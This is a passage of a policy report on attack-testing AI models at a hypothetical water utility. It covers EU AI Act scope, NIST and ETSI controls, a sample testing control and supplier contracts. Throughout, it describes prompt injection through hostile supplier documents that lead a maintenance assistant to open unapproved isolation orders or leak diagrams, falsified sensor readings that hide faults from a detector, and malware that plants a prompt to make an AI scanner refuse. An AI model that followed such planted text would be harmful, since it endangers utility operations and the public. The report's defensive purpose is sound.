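The last condition means the same detector could be high-risk at one water company but not at another. Operators don't have to tell suppliers about their designation, but they can ask for high-risk compliance when they buy the detector.

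Under the draft, a system is a "safety component" only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, for example by detecting a situation that may directly lead to physical harm. The draft excludes systems that only improve efficiency or inform staff.

*Recital 55*, part of the AI Act's introduction, says that systems used only for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples from the draft guidelines, applies this to a model that monitors a power grid's network for intruders. Article 15 would therefore not apply to that model, although it is one of the models an intruder has most reason to deceive. An attacker who evades it may gain time to reach the equipment that controls the grid.

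The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out. They also predate the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment to the Act adopted on 8 July 2026. Under the amendment, systems used solely for purposes such as convenience or performance optimisation are not safety components unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The full text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

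### Eastmere's three systems under the AI Act

Suppose Eastmere is in the EU and its government has designated it a critical entity. The table compares its systems with the Commission's examples.

| System | Closest examples | Probably high-risk? | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand forecaster | Forecasting energy demand to optimise a grid: not high-risk | No, with some doubt | Eastmere |
| Anomaly detector | Water pressure sensor: high-risk. Predictive maintenance of gas pipelines: not high-risk | Yes, with considerable doubt | Control-room supplier |
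| Maintenance assistant | Managing trouble tickets; answering questions from a technical guide: not high-risk | No | Software company |

The Commission excludes even a grid-imbalance forecast that could mislead staff and affect the grid's stability, because its link to harm is not direct. The link is also indirect for Eastmere's forecaster, since staff and reservoirs come between the forecast and the customer. But the Omnibus creates doubt about Eastmere's case. If a forecast that is too low can drain the reservoirs and let dirty groundwater into the pipes, someone could argue that the forecaster's failure would endanger health. That argument would be stronger for a utility with little storage.

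The Commission's examples give mixed guidance on the detector. The Commission treats a model that finds anomalies in grid data as high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as load distribution or shutdown, but not a model that warns the control centre of a coming outage if the warning is only one of several precautions. Eastmere's detector also warns a control room, but it monitors pressure and chlorine, which directly affect whether the water is safe to drink, as well as pump vibration, which is closer to predictive maintenance. Because one product does both jobs, the cautious reading is that the whole product is high-risk.

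Having a person respond to each alarm would not exempt the supplier's detector from the high-risk category. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that, under the draft, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk. The supplier also could not avoid the category by calling the detector a cybersecurity product, because it looks for worn bearings as well as intruders.

Independent safeguards make more difference. The Commission excludes the gas pipeline model partly because other safety systems keep working without it. The temperature switch that protects Eastmere's pumps would therefore weaken the case for treating the vibration alarms as high-risk. It would not change the case for the chlorine alarms, because it does not affect dosing.

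The assistant is the easiest of the three systems to attack but the least likely to count as high-risk. It could become high-risk if Eastmere gave it more to do. Under the draft, linked systems are assessed as a whole when their combined actions serve a high-risk purpose. If the detector sent chlorine alarms straight to the assistant, and the assistant then opened orders to adjust the dose, a regulator could treat the two as one high-risk system.

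Eastmere could also become a provider by accident. Data Protection Report notes that this happens when an organisation uses a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose. If staff began asking the assistant whether the latest pressure readings were safe, and Eastmere made this its method of monitoring, Eastmere could take on the provider's duties, including those in Article 15. Under the Omnibus, the original provider would then have to share known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it had clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Eastmere should check its contract for that statement before expanding the assistant's role.

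### Later deadlines and an unfinished standard

The rules for high-risk uses in infrastructure were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

Eastmere's detector is already in use, so it could stay outside Article 15 for years. The supplier updates it remotely, and each update raises the question of whether the change is significant enough to bring the detector under the article. A supplier that wants to avoid the duty has a reason to make many small changes instead of one large one. If Eastmere is a public authority rather than a city-owned company, the 2030 deadline may limit the delay.

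Suppliers also lack a standard that defines what is enough. If a provider follows a harmonised standard whose reference the EU has published in the Official Journal, its system is presumed to comply. The two European bodies responsible for these standards, CEN and CENELEC, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), as updated on 21 October 2026, lists one standard as finished, on quality management, and the rest as still in development. ETSI's standard on AI security is finished, but following it does not create this presumption.

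The draft on cybersecurity is CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), which was open for public comment from 15 May to 14 July 2026. It covers the same attacks as Article 15 and, according to its abstract on StandICT.eu, gives objective criteria for judging technical solutions. Such criteria could leave providers less freedom to choose an easy test. The German standards body DIN (2026) says the draft deals with security specific to AI and is mainly for organisations that put high-risk systems on the market or into service. Eastmere could use the criteria in its own tests even if none of its systems is high-risk.

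The first edition may have gaps that reviewers already know about. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in 2025 that AI standards can skip the final vote if the public consultation goes well. Comments from the consultation then wait until the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). For example, if reviewers objected that the draft allowed testing with fixed attacks only, suppliers could still rely on that text until the next version came out.

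The Omnibus also links Article 15 to the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital elements. A high-risk system that meets certain conditions under that law counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. This could save the detector's supplier a second assessment. The supplier would still have to address evasion, because one condition is that the product's declaration of conformity shows the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

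### What duties on model developers leave untested

The AI Act explicitly requires adversarial testing only in Article 55. The article applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk. They must test their models adversarially to find large-scale risks, such as help with weapons or serious cyberattacks. They must also document the tests and protect the models against theft and tampering.

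A U.S. Senate (2026) bill from July also focuses on developers. It would enable testing of frontier models before their public release, and it refers to NIST's description of attacks on machine learning. That reference could bring evasion, poisoning and prompt injection into federal testing. But these tests would happen before anyone connected the model to a utility's documents or tools.

The model behind Eastmere's assistant may well fall under Article 55. Its developer's tests could help Eastmere choose a supplier by showing how often the model follows hostile text in general. But they could not show whether Eastmere's maintenance system rejects an unapproved isolation order, whether the assistant's account can close orders, or whether its answers can send a network diagram to an outside server, because those weaknesses exist only at Eastmere or in the supplier's product.

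Article 55 also does not cover the demand forecaster or the anomaly detector, because neither is a general-purpose model. If the detector is exempt from Article 15 because it is an older system, no provision of the AI Act would require anyone to test whether an intruder can hide a chlorine fault from it. Eastmere would then have only its general duty under NIS2 to manage the risk, and would have to decide for itself whether that duty includes an attack test.

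## How can model testing be written into a baseline?

Eastmere would not have to work out alone what its general duty requires if its baseline contained a control on attack testing. Authorities could add one by widening an existing testing control, writing an overlay, adopting a separate standard for AI security, or including AI in threat-led penetration tests. In each case, the control needs to be detailed enough for two assessors to reach the same verdict.

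### Four routes

Organisations can easily widen NIST's penetration testing control, CA-8, to cover AI models. *CA-8 Penetration Testing* leaves blanks for the organisation to fill in how often to test and which systems to test. Eastmere could write "every year" and "the maintenance system, including the assistant, the documents it reads and the tools it can use" without waiting for NIST to change the control.

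A wider scope still leaves the testers free to choose the attacks. Under NIST's guidance on CA-8, testers should have expertise in networks, operating systems or applications. Testers with that background might spend two weeks on the search form and send the assistant one hostile bulletin. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8 Mappings* reproduces NIST's point that a test measures resistance within limits of time, resources and skill. If the control doesn't set those limits, an operator can choose a test that its model will pass.

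An overlay can be more exact because NIST's template has fields for new control wording, filled-in values, guidance and the reference numbers of relevant attacks. A testing control could therefore name evasion attacks and set how often to test for them. The January outline rewords none of its 11 example controls and fills in a value for only one, the schedule for vulnerability scans. The rest is guidance, which explains a control without adding requirements.

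Overlays have also been slow to appear. NIST originally aimed to publish a draft for comment early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. A year later, its project page still listed only the outline. A small utility that follows CISA's goals would have to adopt NIST's moderate baseline before it could use the overlay, because the overlay builds on that baseline.

ETSI's separate standard already exists. It went from a UK code of practice to a European Standard in 11 months, probably in part because it built on that code and on earlier guidelines from the NCSC and CISA, as techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* describes. It also divides duties between developers and system operators, which CA-8 does not. But to get its testing requirement, which does not name any attack, Eastmere would have to adopt 13 principles that range from staff training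 to the disposal of old models.

Threat-led tests, such as those under DORA, are the most realistic of the four. They show whether staff notice a subverted model and what an intruder can do next. But they are rare and expensive, and the testers may never attack the model. An authority that already runs such tests could include AI in the next scope it approves, but no such programme covers Eastmere.

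| Route | Speed | Precision | Burden | Ease of audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widen an existing control | Fast: an operator can do it alone | Low, unless an annex sets the attacks | Low to medium | Easy to check that a test took place, harder to judge its quality |
| Overlay | Slow so far | Potentially high | Medium, or high without the underlying baseline | Good if the control wording changes, poor if only the guidance does |
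| Separate standard | Available now | Low on attacks, good on roles | Medium to high | Poor for testing |
| Threat-led test | Fast only where a programme exists | High for one realistic attack, low for failure rates | High | Good for the process, poor for comparing models |

For a utility like Eastmere, the best choice is to widen the existing control and attach a short annex that specifies the attacks, the attacker's access and the depth of the test. NIST or a sector body could later turn the annex into an overlay. The annex should contain several small requirements instead of one large one, so that an assessor can answer yes or no to each. PCI DSS, the security standard for organisations that handle payment cards, does this for penetration tests. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 CA-8* lists separate items for defining a method, testing internally each year, testing externally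 each year and fixing the weaknesses found.

An authority that wants every utility to test its AI models should probably make the control binding, or make funding or insurance depend on it, because good wording alone does not make operators comply. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, reviewed a decade of voluntary cybersecurity guidance in *Principles for Reducing AI Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructure* (2023). The guidance had not produced a common minimum across sectors, and the sectors with a history of security regulation, such as electricity, had made the most progress. This is a correlation, and those sectors may also have had more money.

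### What the control has to fix

**Scope.** The control should apply to individual models. A 2013 executive order had the US government list the companies where a cyber incident could be catastrophic. MITRE reports that officials quickly learned from the list whom to talk to, but not where in each company to apply security requirements. Listing only "Eastmere" would be too broad because its three models need different tests. The scope should also include models inside purchased products, or the utility could leave out the detector because it was bought as control-room software.

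A baseline control should name the intended effect and the route, such as a false work order triggered through a supplier's document, and leave the exact wording of the attack to the testers. It should also state what the attacker knows and controls. A requirement to "test against adversarial attacks" alone would allow a test that uses only random noise.

MITRE recommends that authorities define an unacceptable consequence before deciding how much security a model needs. The scenarios can be broad. Eastmere only has to ask what could happen if an attacker chose the model's output for a day, which its engineers could discuss in an afternoon. They should count a safeguard only if it works without the model and someone has tested it. Otherwise, a utility could put every model in the lightest tier by pointing to an approval step that staff routinely skip.

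A fixed testing interval is not enough for models, so the control should also list the changes that trigger a retest: a new model version, new standing instructions, a new data source, or a new tool or permission. UpGuard's *CA-8*, a page from a security software company, says most organisations treat penetration testing as an annual checkbox. The company sells an alternative, but a yearly test would miss most changes to the assistant.

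The control should require a short, mostly automated test after every change, because it may not be clear whether a change was significant until the model is tested. The full test should follow if the result is poor or if the change clearly opens a new route for attackers.

**Independence.** NIST lets organizations use a risk assessment to decide how independent the tester must be, according to Open Security Architecture's copy of CA-8. An Eastmere engineer who did not build the forecaster is probably independent enough to test it. The detector's supplier would lose sales if its product failed the test, so someone else should run or check it. An outside firm also has a conflict of interest if it sells the filter it is testing.

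The test records must state which model version, instructions and permissions the assistant had when it was attacked, because a report that names only "the assistant" is of little use. The testers should also keep records of failed attempts, which an assessor needs to calculate the attacks' success rate or find scoring errors. Eastmere should restrict access to the records because they contain attacks that work.

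A weakness in a model may have no reliable repair, so the control needs one deadline for limiting the damage and another for the repair. ETSI recommends that system operators be able to restore "a known good state", and NIST lists its control on fail-safe procedures, SI-17, as a candidate for the overlay. Restoring last month's version of the assistant helps if an update introduced the weakness. If that version also follows instructions in hostile bulletins, Eastmere has to remove one of the assistant's permissions or switch it off.

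### What testers can do with each level of access

| Access | What testers can do | What they cannot find out |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send inputs, observe the answers and count successful attacks | Why an attack failed, and whether a different safeguard would have stopped it |
| The whole system | Read logs, switch safeguards off one at a time, try every permission and follow an order into the maintenance system | The worst inputs that someone with the model's parameters could calculate |
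| Parameters | Search for worst-case inputs, inspect the model file and, for some small models, calculate a limit on the damage | How the model behaves with Eastmere's tools, sensors and staff |

Eastmere has all three levels of access to its forecaster. For the assistant, it starts with queries only and needs the supplier's help to get most of the second level. It will probably never get the parameters, which may belong to another company that developed the language model. Not having them matters less because the most important checks on the assistant concern documents, permissions and orders.

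The detector is the harder case. Eastmere's testers should have at least as much access to it as an intruder could get by buying the same control-room software. If the supplier won't give them the model file, it could let them test a copy on its premises. The testers would take away the falsified readings and the results, but not the model's parameters.

### Dividing the work with suppliers

A simple rule is that whoever can change something should test it. The detector's supplier tests the model it sells to every customer, and Eastmere tests its own sensor layout, alarm settings and control room response. The assistant's supplier tests how often the product follows instructions in hostile text, and Eastmere tests the documents, accounts and approval rules it has connected to the product. For the forecaster, Eastmere tests both the model and its own setup.

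The supplier can do its part once for all customers, provided that the evidence lets each customer see whether it applies to them. A useful test report gives:

- the product version, standing instructions, safeguards and tools in the test
- what the attacker knew and controlled, and the number of attempts
- results by technique, including the attacks that succeeded
- who ran the test, with which attack tool
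- known weaknesses that the supplier has not repaired.

Suppose the assistant's supplier reports that none of 5,000 attempted attacks succeeded, but it tested a version that could only search manuals. The report would then give Eastmere some evidence about data leaks but none about false work orders, and a certificate marked "passed" would not show that difference.

ETSI recommends that developers document a model's training data, limits, guardrails and possible failures, and keep a log of changes to its standing instructions. Under the standard, a system operator that uses a poorly documented model must justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add controls to reduce it. If the detector's supplier refused to provide any documentation, Eastmere could keep the product but would have to meet these requirements.

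Eastmere can only do its part if the contract allows it. The contract should include:

- permission for Eastmere and its testers to attack the product in an agreed environment
- a test copy with the same model and safeguards as the live product, and logs of the passages that the model reads and the tools it calls
- the full findings of the supplier's own tests, in confidence
- notice of changes to the model, its instructions or its safeguards, with early access to the new version
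- the right to stay on the old version until Eastmere has tested the new one, except for urgent security fixes
- deadlines for repairs, and the right to switch off the AI features without losing the rest of the product
- the same obligations for any company that provides the underlying model.

A utility that serves 200,000 people may not be able to get these terms from a large software company. Several utilities could negotiate together, or the baseline could require the terms, so that a supplier that refused them would lose the whole sector's business.

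### Checking model files

The supplier sends each new version of the detector as a file, and Eastmere needs to know who made the file and whether anyone has altered it. ETSI requires developers to publish a cryptographic hash for any model component they make available to others. A hash is a short code calculated from the file's contents, and changing a single parameter produces a different code. Eastmere calculates the hash of the file it received and compares the result with the published hash.

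If an intruder controls the supplier's download page, they can replace both the file and the hash. Eastmere should therefore get the hash through a separate channel or, better, check a digital signature. The supplier creates the signature with a secret key, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. The control-room software should repeat the check whenever it loads the model, because someone could alter the file after installation. Loading a model file can also run hidden code, so Eastmere should first open it on an isolated computer.

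A signature does not protect against an attacker inside the supplier, so Eastmere also needs a record of which earlier model its model came from, who trained it further and on what data. NIST lists controls on integrity, provenance and authenticity as candidates for its overlay. Even a full record would only help Eastmere trace a problem that someone had already discovered.

### When a hosted model changes without notice

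Eastmere has no file it can check for the assistant. The supplier can replace the model overnight, and the technicians might notice only a change in tone. ETSI requires system operators to tell users before updating a model, so Eastmere could breach that requirement if its supplier doesn't tell it about an update.

The best protection is an interface that reports the exact model version and lets the customer stay on it. Eastmere should also run the same small test every night, because the supplier may change a filter or the standing instructions without changing the version number. For example, Eastmere could send 50 hostile bulletins to a test copy of the assistant and raise an alert if the assistant follows four or more.

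Suppose the assistant normally follows 2% of such bulletins and the results are independent. A false alert would then occur about once every eight weeks. If a new model follows 20%, the test will detect the change on the first night more than 99% of the time. If the rate rises from 2% to 5%, the chance of detecting the change on any one night is about 24%, so Eastmere should also look at the total over several weeks. The test has to run on the configuration that technicians use, or it will miss changes that affect only the live product.

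After an alert, the assistant should lose its access to work orders and confidential files until Eastmere has run the short test and asked the supplier what changed. This will slightly inconvenience technicians for a day or two. If the supplier keeps making changes without notice, Eastmere will have to either restrict the assistant permanently or change suppliers.

### A baseline for the companies that supply foundation models

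Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, would start with the AI industry. ARI's *The Invisible Backbone*, published in August 2026, argues that a handful of companies, using substantially overlapping training data, develop the foundation models on which other sectors build. NIST calls this an "algorithmic monoculture", in which many sectors rely on the same model and may fail together. A flaw in one model could reach hospitals, banks and utilities at once, and none of them could repair it. AI companies have commercial reasons to protect their property, but ARI argues that this protection "stops at the firm's perimeter".

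ARI therefore wants the President to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector with its own lead agency. It asks CISA and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to publish security baselines for AI data centres. Congress could also direct CISA to set up a task force to audit the data centres and work with AI companies on enforceable standards for everything from chips to the delivery of AI services. These measures would not require utilities to test their own models.

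The shared weaknesses that Zou and colleagues found across models support part of ARI's case. ARI also cites a July 2025 incident involving Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant. An attacker got malicious instructions into the official version, which had 964,000 installations, and only a syntax error stopped them from running. The incident shows how widely a compromise at one supplier can spread. But the attacker changed the software around the model, so securing the foundation model would not have prevented the attack.

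The main objection is that a model's risk depends on how each operator connects it. One utility might use a language model to search manuals and block it from contacting any outside address, while another uses the same model to open isolation orders that technicians carry out without approval. The same hostile bulletin would produce a bad answer at the first utility and stop a pump at the second, a difference that no test by the model's developer would reveal.

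MITRE says widely used foundation models can spread disruption unusually far, and suggests giving them particular attention. But it also calls them only part of the risk, says infrastructure is critical only in a particular context, and prefers requirements aimed at the source of a risk to blanket ones. ARI partly agrees. It wants CISA and NIST to classify AI systems by use, sector and possible impact as well as by how advanced they are.

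A baseline for suppliers is worth having because only they can protect the model's parameters from tampering, screen its training data and reduce how often it follows instructions in hostile text. It would also save thousands of operators from repeating the same tests. Each operator would still have to test its own connections, and the baseline would do little to protect Eastmere's detector and forecaster, which are not built on foundation models.

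### A sample control for Eastmere

The control below is an illustration. No authority has adopted it, and another utility would need different figures.

*Illustrative control: attack testing of AI models*

1. **Register.** The utility lists every AI model whose output staff or equipment use to supply water, including models inside purchased products. Each entry gives the version, inputs, tools, permissions, supplier and tier.
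2. **Tiers.** Tier 1 is for models whose errors show on independent instruments at least four hours before customers could come to harm. Tier 2 is for models that staff rely on to notice danger. Tier 3 is for models that read text from outside the utility and can take actions or see confidential data. A model that fits several tiers must meet the requirements of each, and a model that fits none goes in Tier 2.
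3. **Tests.** The utility completes the full test in the table before first use and then at the stated interval. A supplier's test counts for the parts of the product that all customers share, if it meets the same conditions.
4. **Changes.** The utility runs the short test before staff use a new model version, new standing instructions, or a new data source, tool, permission or safeguard. Retraining creates a new version. If a supplier makes a change without notice, the utility runs the short test within 24 hours of detecting it. In Tiers 2 and 3, the full test must follow within 30 days if the change is a new model version, a new source of outside material or a new tool. In every tier, a worse result in the short test also triggers the full test.
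5. **Model files.** The utility verifies the supplier's signature before installing a model file and keeps the last approved version.
6. **Evidence.** For three years, the utility keeps the tested configuration, the name of the attack tool, every attempt and its outcome, a person's review of the scoring, and the signed decision.
7. **Failure.** If a model fails, the utility applies the fallback and completes the repair and a new full test by the deadlines in the table. The fallback stays in place until the model passes.
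8. **Exceptions.** If a supplier refuses access, the utility records the refusal and runs the strongest test that it can. A senior manager signs the exception, which expires after 12 months.

| | Tier 1: demand forecaster | Tier 2: anomaly detector | Tier 3: maintenance assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Controls the weather feed and can query a copy of the model | Controls all readings from one controller and has a copy of the detector | Can add one supplier document or use a low-access account; knows the safeguards |
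| Full test | Random and worst-case temperature errors of up to 2°C on 30 recorded days, ten of them hot; loss of the feed | Replay and white-box search in 20 fault scenarios on a test rig; attempts to cause false alarms | Hostile and false documents in 20 scenarios, with 300 adaptive attempts each; stored notes; direct questions; checks of every permission, limit and connector |
| Pass | At least four hours between the low-reservoir warning and loss of supply; the model reports a lost feed | An alarm or an independent safeguard acts within ten minutes in every scenario; no more than five false alarms a day | No unapproved isolation order reaches a technician; no planted marker leaves; every check passes; 90% of ordinary questions answered correctly |
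| Short test | Old and new models compared on protected past readings | The same comparison, plus the most successful earlier attacks | 60 hostile documents and all yes-or-no checks |
| Tester | Staff who did not build the model | Testers independent of the supplier | Outside testers who have attacked language models before |
| Interval | Two years | One year | Six months |
| Fallback | Plan pumping from past demand, within seven days | Hourly manual checks of the affected equipment, within 24 hours | No access to work orders or confidential files, within one hour |
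| Repair and retest | 180 days | 90 days | 30 days |

The forecaster gets the light tier because Eastmere's reservoirs give staff time to correct a bad forecast, and Eastmere's engineers can run the whole test on recorded data. A utility with two hours of storage would have to put the same forecaster in Tier 2. The assistant has the shortest deadlines because outsiders can reach it by email and its fallback is easy to apply. The detector's fallback adds manual checks and leaves the detector running, because removing it quickly could do more harm than a weakness that only an intruder in the plant network can exploit.

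### How an assessor would check it

The assessor should start with purchase records and network logs, which may show a product or an outside AI service that the utility left out of its register. The assessor then picks at least one model from each tier and compares its documents with the live system.

| Requirement | What the assessor does | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Register | Compares the assistant's permissions with its entry | The account can close orders, but the entry mentions only opening them |
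| Tier | Reads the reservoir records behind the four-hour claim | On the hottest days, the reserve lasted three hours |
| Tests | Compares the version in the test report with the version in use | The report covers a version that Eastmere no longer runs |
| Changes | Matches the supplier's change log with the dates of the retests | A new model arrived on 3 March and passed the short test, but there was no full test by 2 April |
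| Model files | Watches an engineer try to load a deliberately altered copy on the test system | The software loads it |
| Evidence | Draws ten attempts at random and looks for their effects in the test database | The scorer recorded a failure, but the database contains a false order |
| Failure | Checks when the account lost its permissions | Eastmere removed them after two days instead of one hour |
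| Exceptions | Looks for the signature and the expiry date | The exception for the detector expired in May |

Some checks are easy to repeat. A tester can resubmit an unapproved isolation order while the assessor watches, and an engineer can rerun the forecaster on one of its recorded days. For the detector, the assessor can take one scenario from the test rig and count the minutes from the start of the fault to the alarm.

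Interviews help assessors understand the records. MITRE's *SAFEAI Full Report* has an appendix of more than 30 pages with questions and answers for assessment interviews. Control-room staff can describe what they do when the detector fails, and the assessor can compare their account with the written fallback. If an engineer says the assistant resists prompt injection, the assessor still needs to see the attack logs.

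Two assessors should agree on nearly all of these checks, but they may disagree about whether the 20 scenarios are realistic. Eastmere could meet the requirement with 20 versions of one clumsy bulletin. A sector body such as WaterISAC could reduce this problem by maintaining a common set of scenarios, keeping some secret until the test and replacing part of the set each year. Eastmere's testers would then add a few that depend on local knowledge, such as which pump is hardest to do without in August.

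## Does this testing protect services better than other measures?

A control like the sample one takes money and staff away from other security work. Attackers who have disrupted essential services have mostly exploited exposed equipment and weak passwords, and there appears to be no confirmed public case of anyone harming such a service by misleading its AI model. An operator that can't afford every measure therefore has good reason to ask whether attack tests should be among the first.

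### What attackers have done so far

In late July 2026, attackers took over controllers at American water utilities. They found the devices on the internet, then changed the devices' passwords and network addresses so that staff could no longer monitor or control the equipment. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) lists pressure loss and flooding among the effects. SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA* reports that CISA later put the number of water systems attacked that month at more than 100. WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* describes how some utilities had to issue boil-water notices and run their plants by hand for long periods.

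Between November 2023 and January 2024, attackers used an old method, exploiting default or missing passwords, to compromise at least 75 Unitronics controllers, according to TechRadar's *We need to stop confusing compliance with security*, which covers a report by the security firm Securin. An attack that probably began with an exposed controller shut a small British power plant for four days in 2026, though the government has not confirmed the details (ITPro's *Iran power plant closure is a warning to all businesses* quotes a security supplier on this point).

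Some recent campaigns did involve AI, but as the attackers' tool. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* describes intruders who used commercial language models to plan and run an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. They stole data but failed to breach the operational systems, according to OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026). In *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (August 2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned of AI-generated scripts that target Siemens controllers.

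The closest case to an attack on a model comes from Ukraine. A Russia-aligned group put a request for help building a nuclear weapon into a comment in a malicious script. ESET, the security company that found the script, thinks the group hoped an AI code scanner would refuse to read further and miss the harmful part. The group usually targets transport and energy, according to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*. ESET does not say what kind of organisation the target was, whether it used such a scanner or whether the trick worked.

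| Case | Weakness the attackers used | Role of AI | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitronics controllers, 2023–24 | Default or missing passwords | None reported | At least 75 controllers compromised |
| US water systems, July 2026 | Controllers exposed to the internet | Possibly scripts for finding controllers | Pressure loss, flooding, boil-water notices |
| Monterrey utility, 2025–26 | Weaknesses in the IT network | Planning and scripting | Stolen data; no breach of OT |
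| Siemens controllers, 2026 | Exposure, weak passwords, known flaws | Writing the attack scripts | Mainly reconnaissance |
| Script sent to a target in Ukraine | An AI scanner's tendency to refuse | Intended victim | Unknown |

Figures for all industries also point to conventional weaknesses. Attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of the breaches in Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). Security Point Break (2026) puts the share for stolen credentials at 13%, down partly because Verizon changed its method. Neither figure is specific to essential services, and an attack on an AI application could also begin with a software flaw or a stolen password.

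Ordinary security also protects Eastmere's detector. The one-controller concealment test assumes that an intruder has taken over one controller. The July attackers used that access crudely, to lock people out, but a more patient attacker could leave the passwords alone and send false readings. Closing the exposed connection would stop both attacks.

### What the record may be missing

In IBM's 2026 survey, about one in five organisations reported an attack on their AI models or applications, which seems to contradict this record. The survey covers many industries, and IBM's annual study recruits companies that have already had a data breach, so the share among all organisations is probably lower. IBM also defines these attacks broadly. *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic* (Joos, 2026) reports that in about a fifth of the affected companies, the attackers got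 in through a programming interface, a connected application or a badly configured cloud service.

Even so, some of the companies suffered prompt injection, with an average loss of $5.89 million. Attacks that reconstruct training data, which Eastmere ranked last for its detector and forecaster, cost slightly more, at $6.07 million.

The best-known figure from IBM, which sells security products, is that 92% of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI. This is weaker evidence for access controls than it sounds, because only 40% of all the organisations used any on their models, according to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*. At least 60% therefore lacked proper controls, and the true share could be close to 92%.

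At a utility, an attack on a model could easily be mistaken for an accident. If Eastmere's detector raises no alarm while a bearing burns out, the engineers will suspect a bad sensor or a badly trained model. To find out that someone had falsified the readings, they would need an independent record of what the sensors measured, which many plants don't keep. A false work order for a real pump would look like a clerical error. Suppliers that fix a hosted model may not tell anyone, and governments withhold details too.

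Attackers could also use a model to hide a conventional attack. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA advise operators to look for controller changes that have no matching work order. At Eastmere, an intruder who could make the assistant open a work order could create one that matches a malicious change.

Under-reporting could hide some cases, but probably not many that caused visible harm, because boil-water notices and power cuts prompt investigations. The count is also low because operators only recently connected language models to important systems. That makes it weak evidence about attacks in 2028, but a utility deciding what to do this year already faces a known danger from exposed controllers, while attacks on models are still mostly a forecast.

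### Small operators and the cost of a test

The United States has about 152,000 public water systems, which often lack defences against attackers, according to experts in CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*. Many haven't fixed the weaknesses that attackers used in July. The attackers targeted two controller models, and Securin reported that 791 controllers of one model were still reachable online on 17 November. A rule on testing AI models would give the operators of these systems another duty that they can't meet.

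Larger organisations also fall short. Bridewell, a British company that sells security services for OT, surveyed 600 security professionals in critical infrastructure. According to Computer Weekly's *AI makes debut in Bridewell cyber security in CNI report*, only 46% described their organisations as compliant with the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework, and 54% with Cyber Essentials, a simpler government scheme. These answers are self-reported, and Bridewell gains from low figures because it sells help with compliance. Another 29% figure, for compliance with NIS2, is even harder to interpret because many British organisations are not subject to that law.

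Martin Riley, Bridewell's technology chief, says that the biggest difficulty with industrial control systems is knowing what equipment is there, and that most organisations lack the budget for tools to find out. An operator that can't list its controllers is unlikely to have a complete register of its AI models.

Published prices for attack tests of a utility's models are hard to find, so this estimate uses assumed figures. Suppose the assistant's full test takes outside testers 20 days and is run twice a year, while the detector's takes 15 days and is run once a year. At $1,500 a day, the testers cost $82,500 a year. Computing adds only $600 for each full test of the assistant, if each of its 6,000 attempts uses 20,000 tokens at $5 per million.

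For Eastmere, $82,500 is about 41 cents a year for each person it serves. For a utility that serves 3,000 people, the same tests would cost $27.50 a person. Qualified testers are also scarce. If one in ten American water systems needed 20 tester-days a year, they would need about 304,000 in total, which is full-time work for about 1,500 people at 200 days each. CISA already rates ordinary outside testing as a high-cost goal, so few small utilities could afford AI attack tests as well.

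Sharing the work would greatly reduce the cost to each utility. If 50 utilities use the same detector and ten of the 15 days concern the product itself, the supplier can arrange that part once. Each utility then pays for five days of its own and a fifth of a day of the shared work. EPA's existing cybersecurity assistance programme for the water sector could deliver such tests, though testing AI models would need different skills.

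The July attacks give another reason to test at the supplier. The FBI and EPA noticed that third parties had set up several victims' networks in similar ways, which may have let the attackers repeat one success across many customers. A badly connected maintenance assistant could spread a weakness to many customers in the same way.

The objection about capacity is right for the smallest operators. A utility with a controller exposed to the internet should fix that before paying for attack tests on its forecasting model. But the objection doesn't justify exempting the supplier, or a utility that can afford to buy an AI agent and connect it to its work orders. A rule could also cover too few operators. Riley points out in ITPro's report that small power plants may fall below the thresholds for regulation, even though the grid increasingly depends on them collectively.

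### False confidence, old checklists and vague definitions

Managers may read "passed" as "safe" and stop looking for weaknesses. Conventional security scans carry the same risk. WaterISAC reports that the July attacks hit water utilities of all sizes, including some with mature security programmes. Some of the exposed equipment was connected through cellular modems that contractors or staff had installed. Routine scans may not have covered those modems, so a utility could have had an accurate, clean scan while its equipment was still exposed.

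Unapproved AI tools are the equivalent of the undocumented modem. Verizon found that employees' use of them had tripled to 45%. Eastmere's assistant could pass its test while technicians paste supplier bulletins and network diagrams into a different chatbot on their phones. A test report that specifies its scope and attacker reduces this risk, but only if the managers who rely on the result know which tools staff use.

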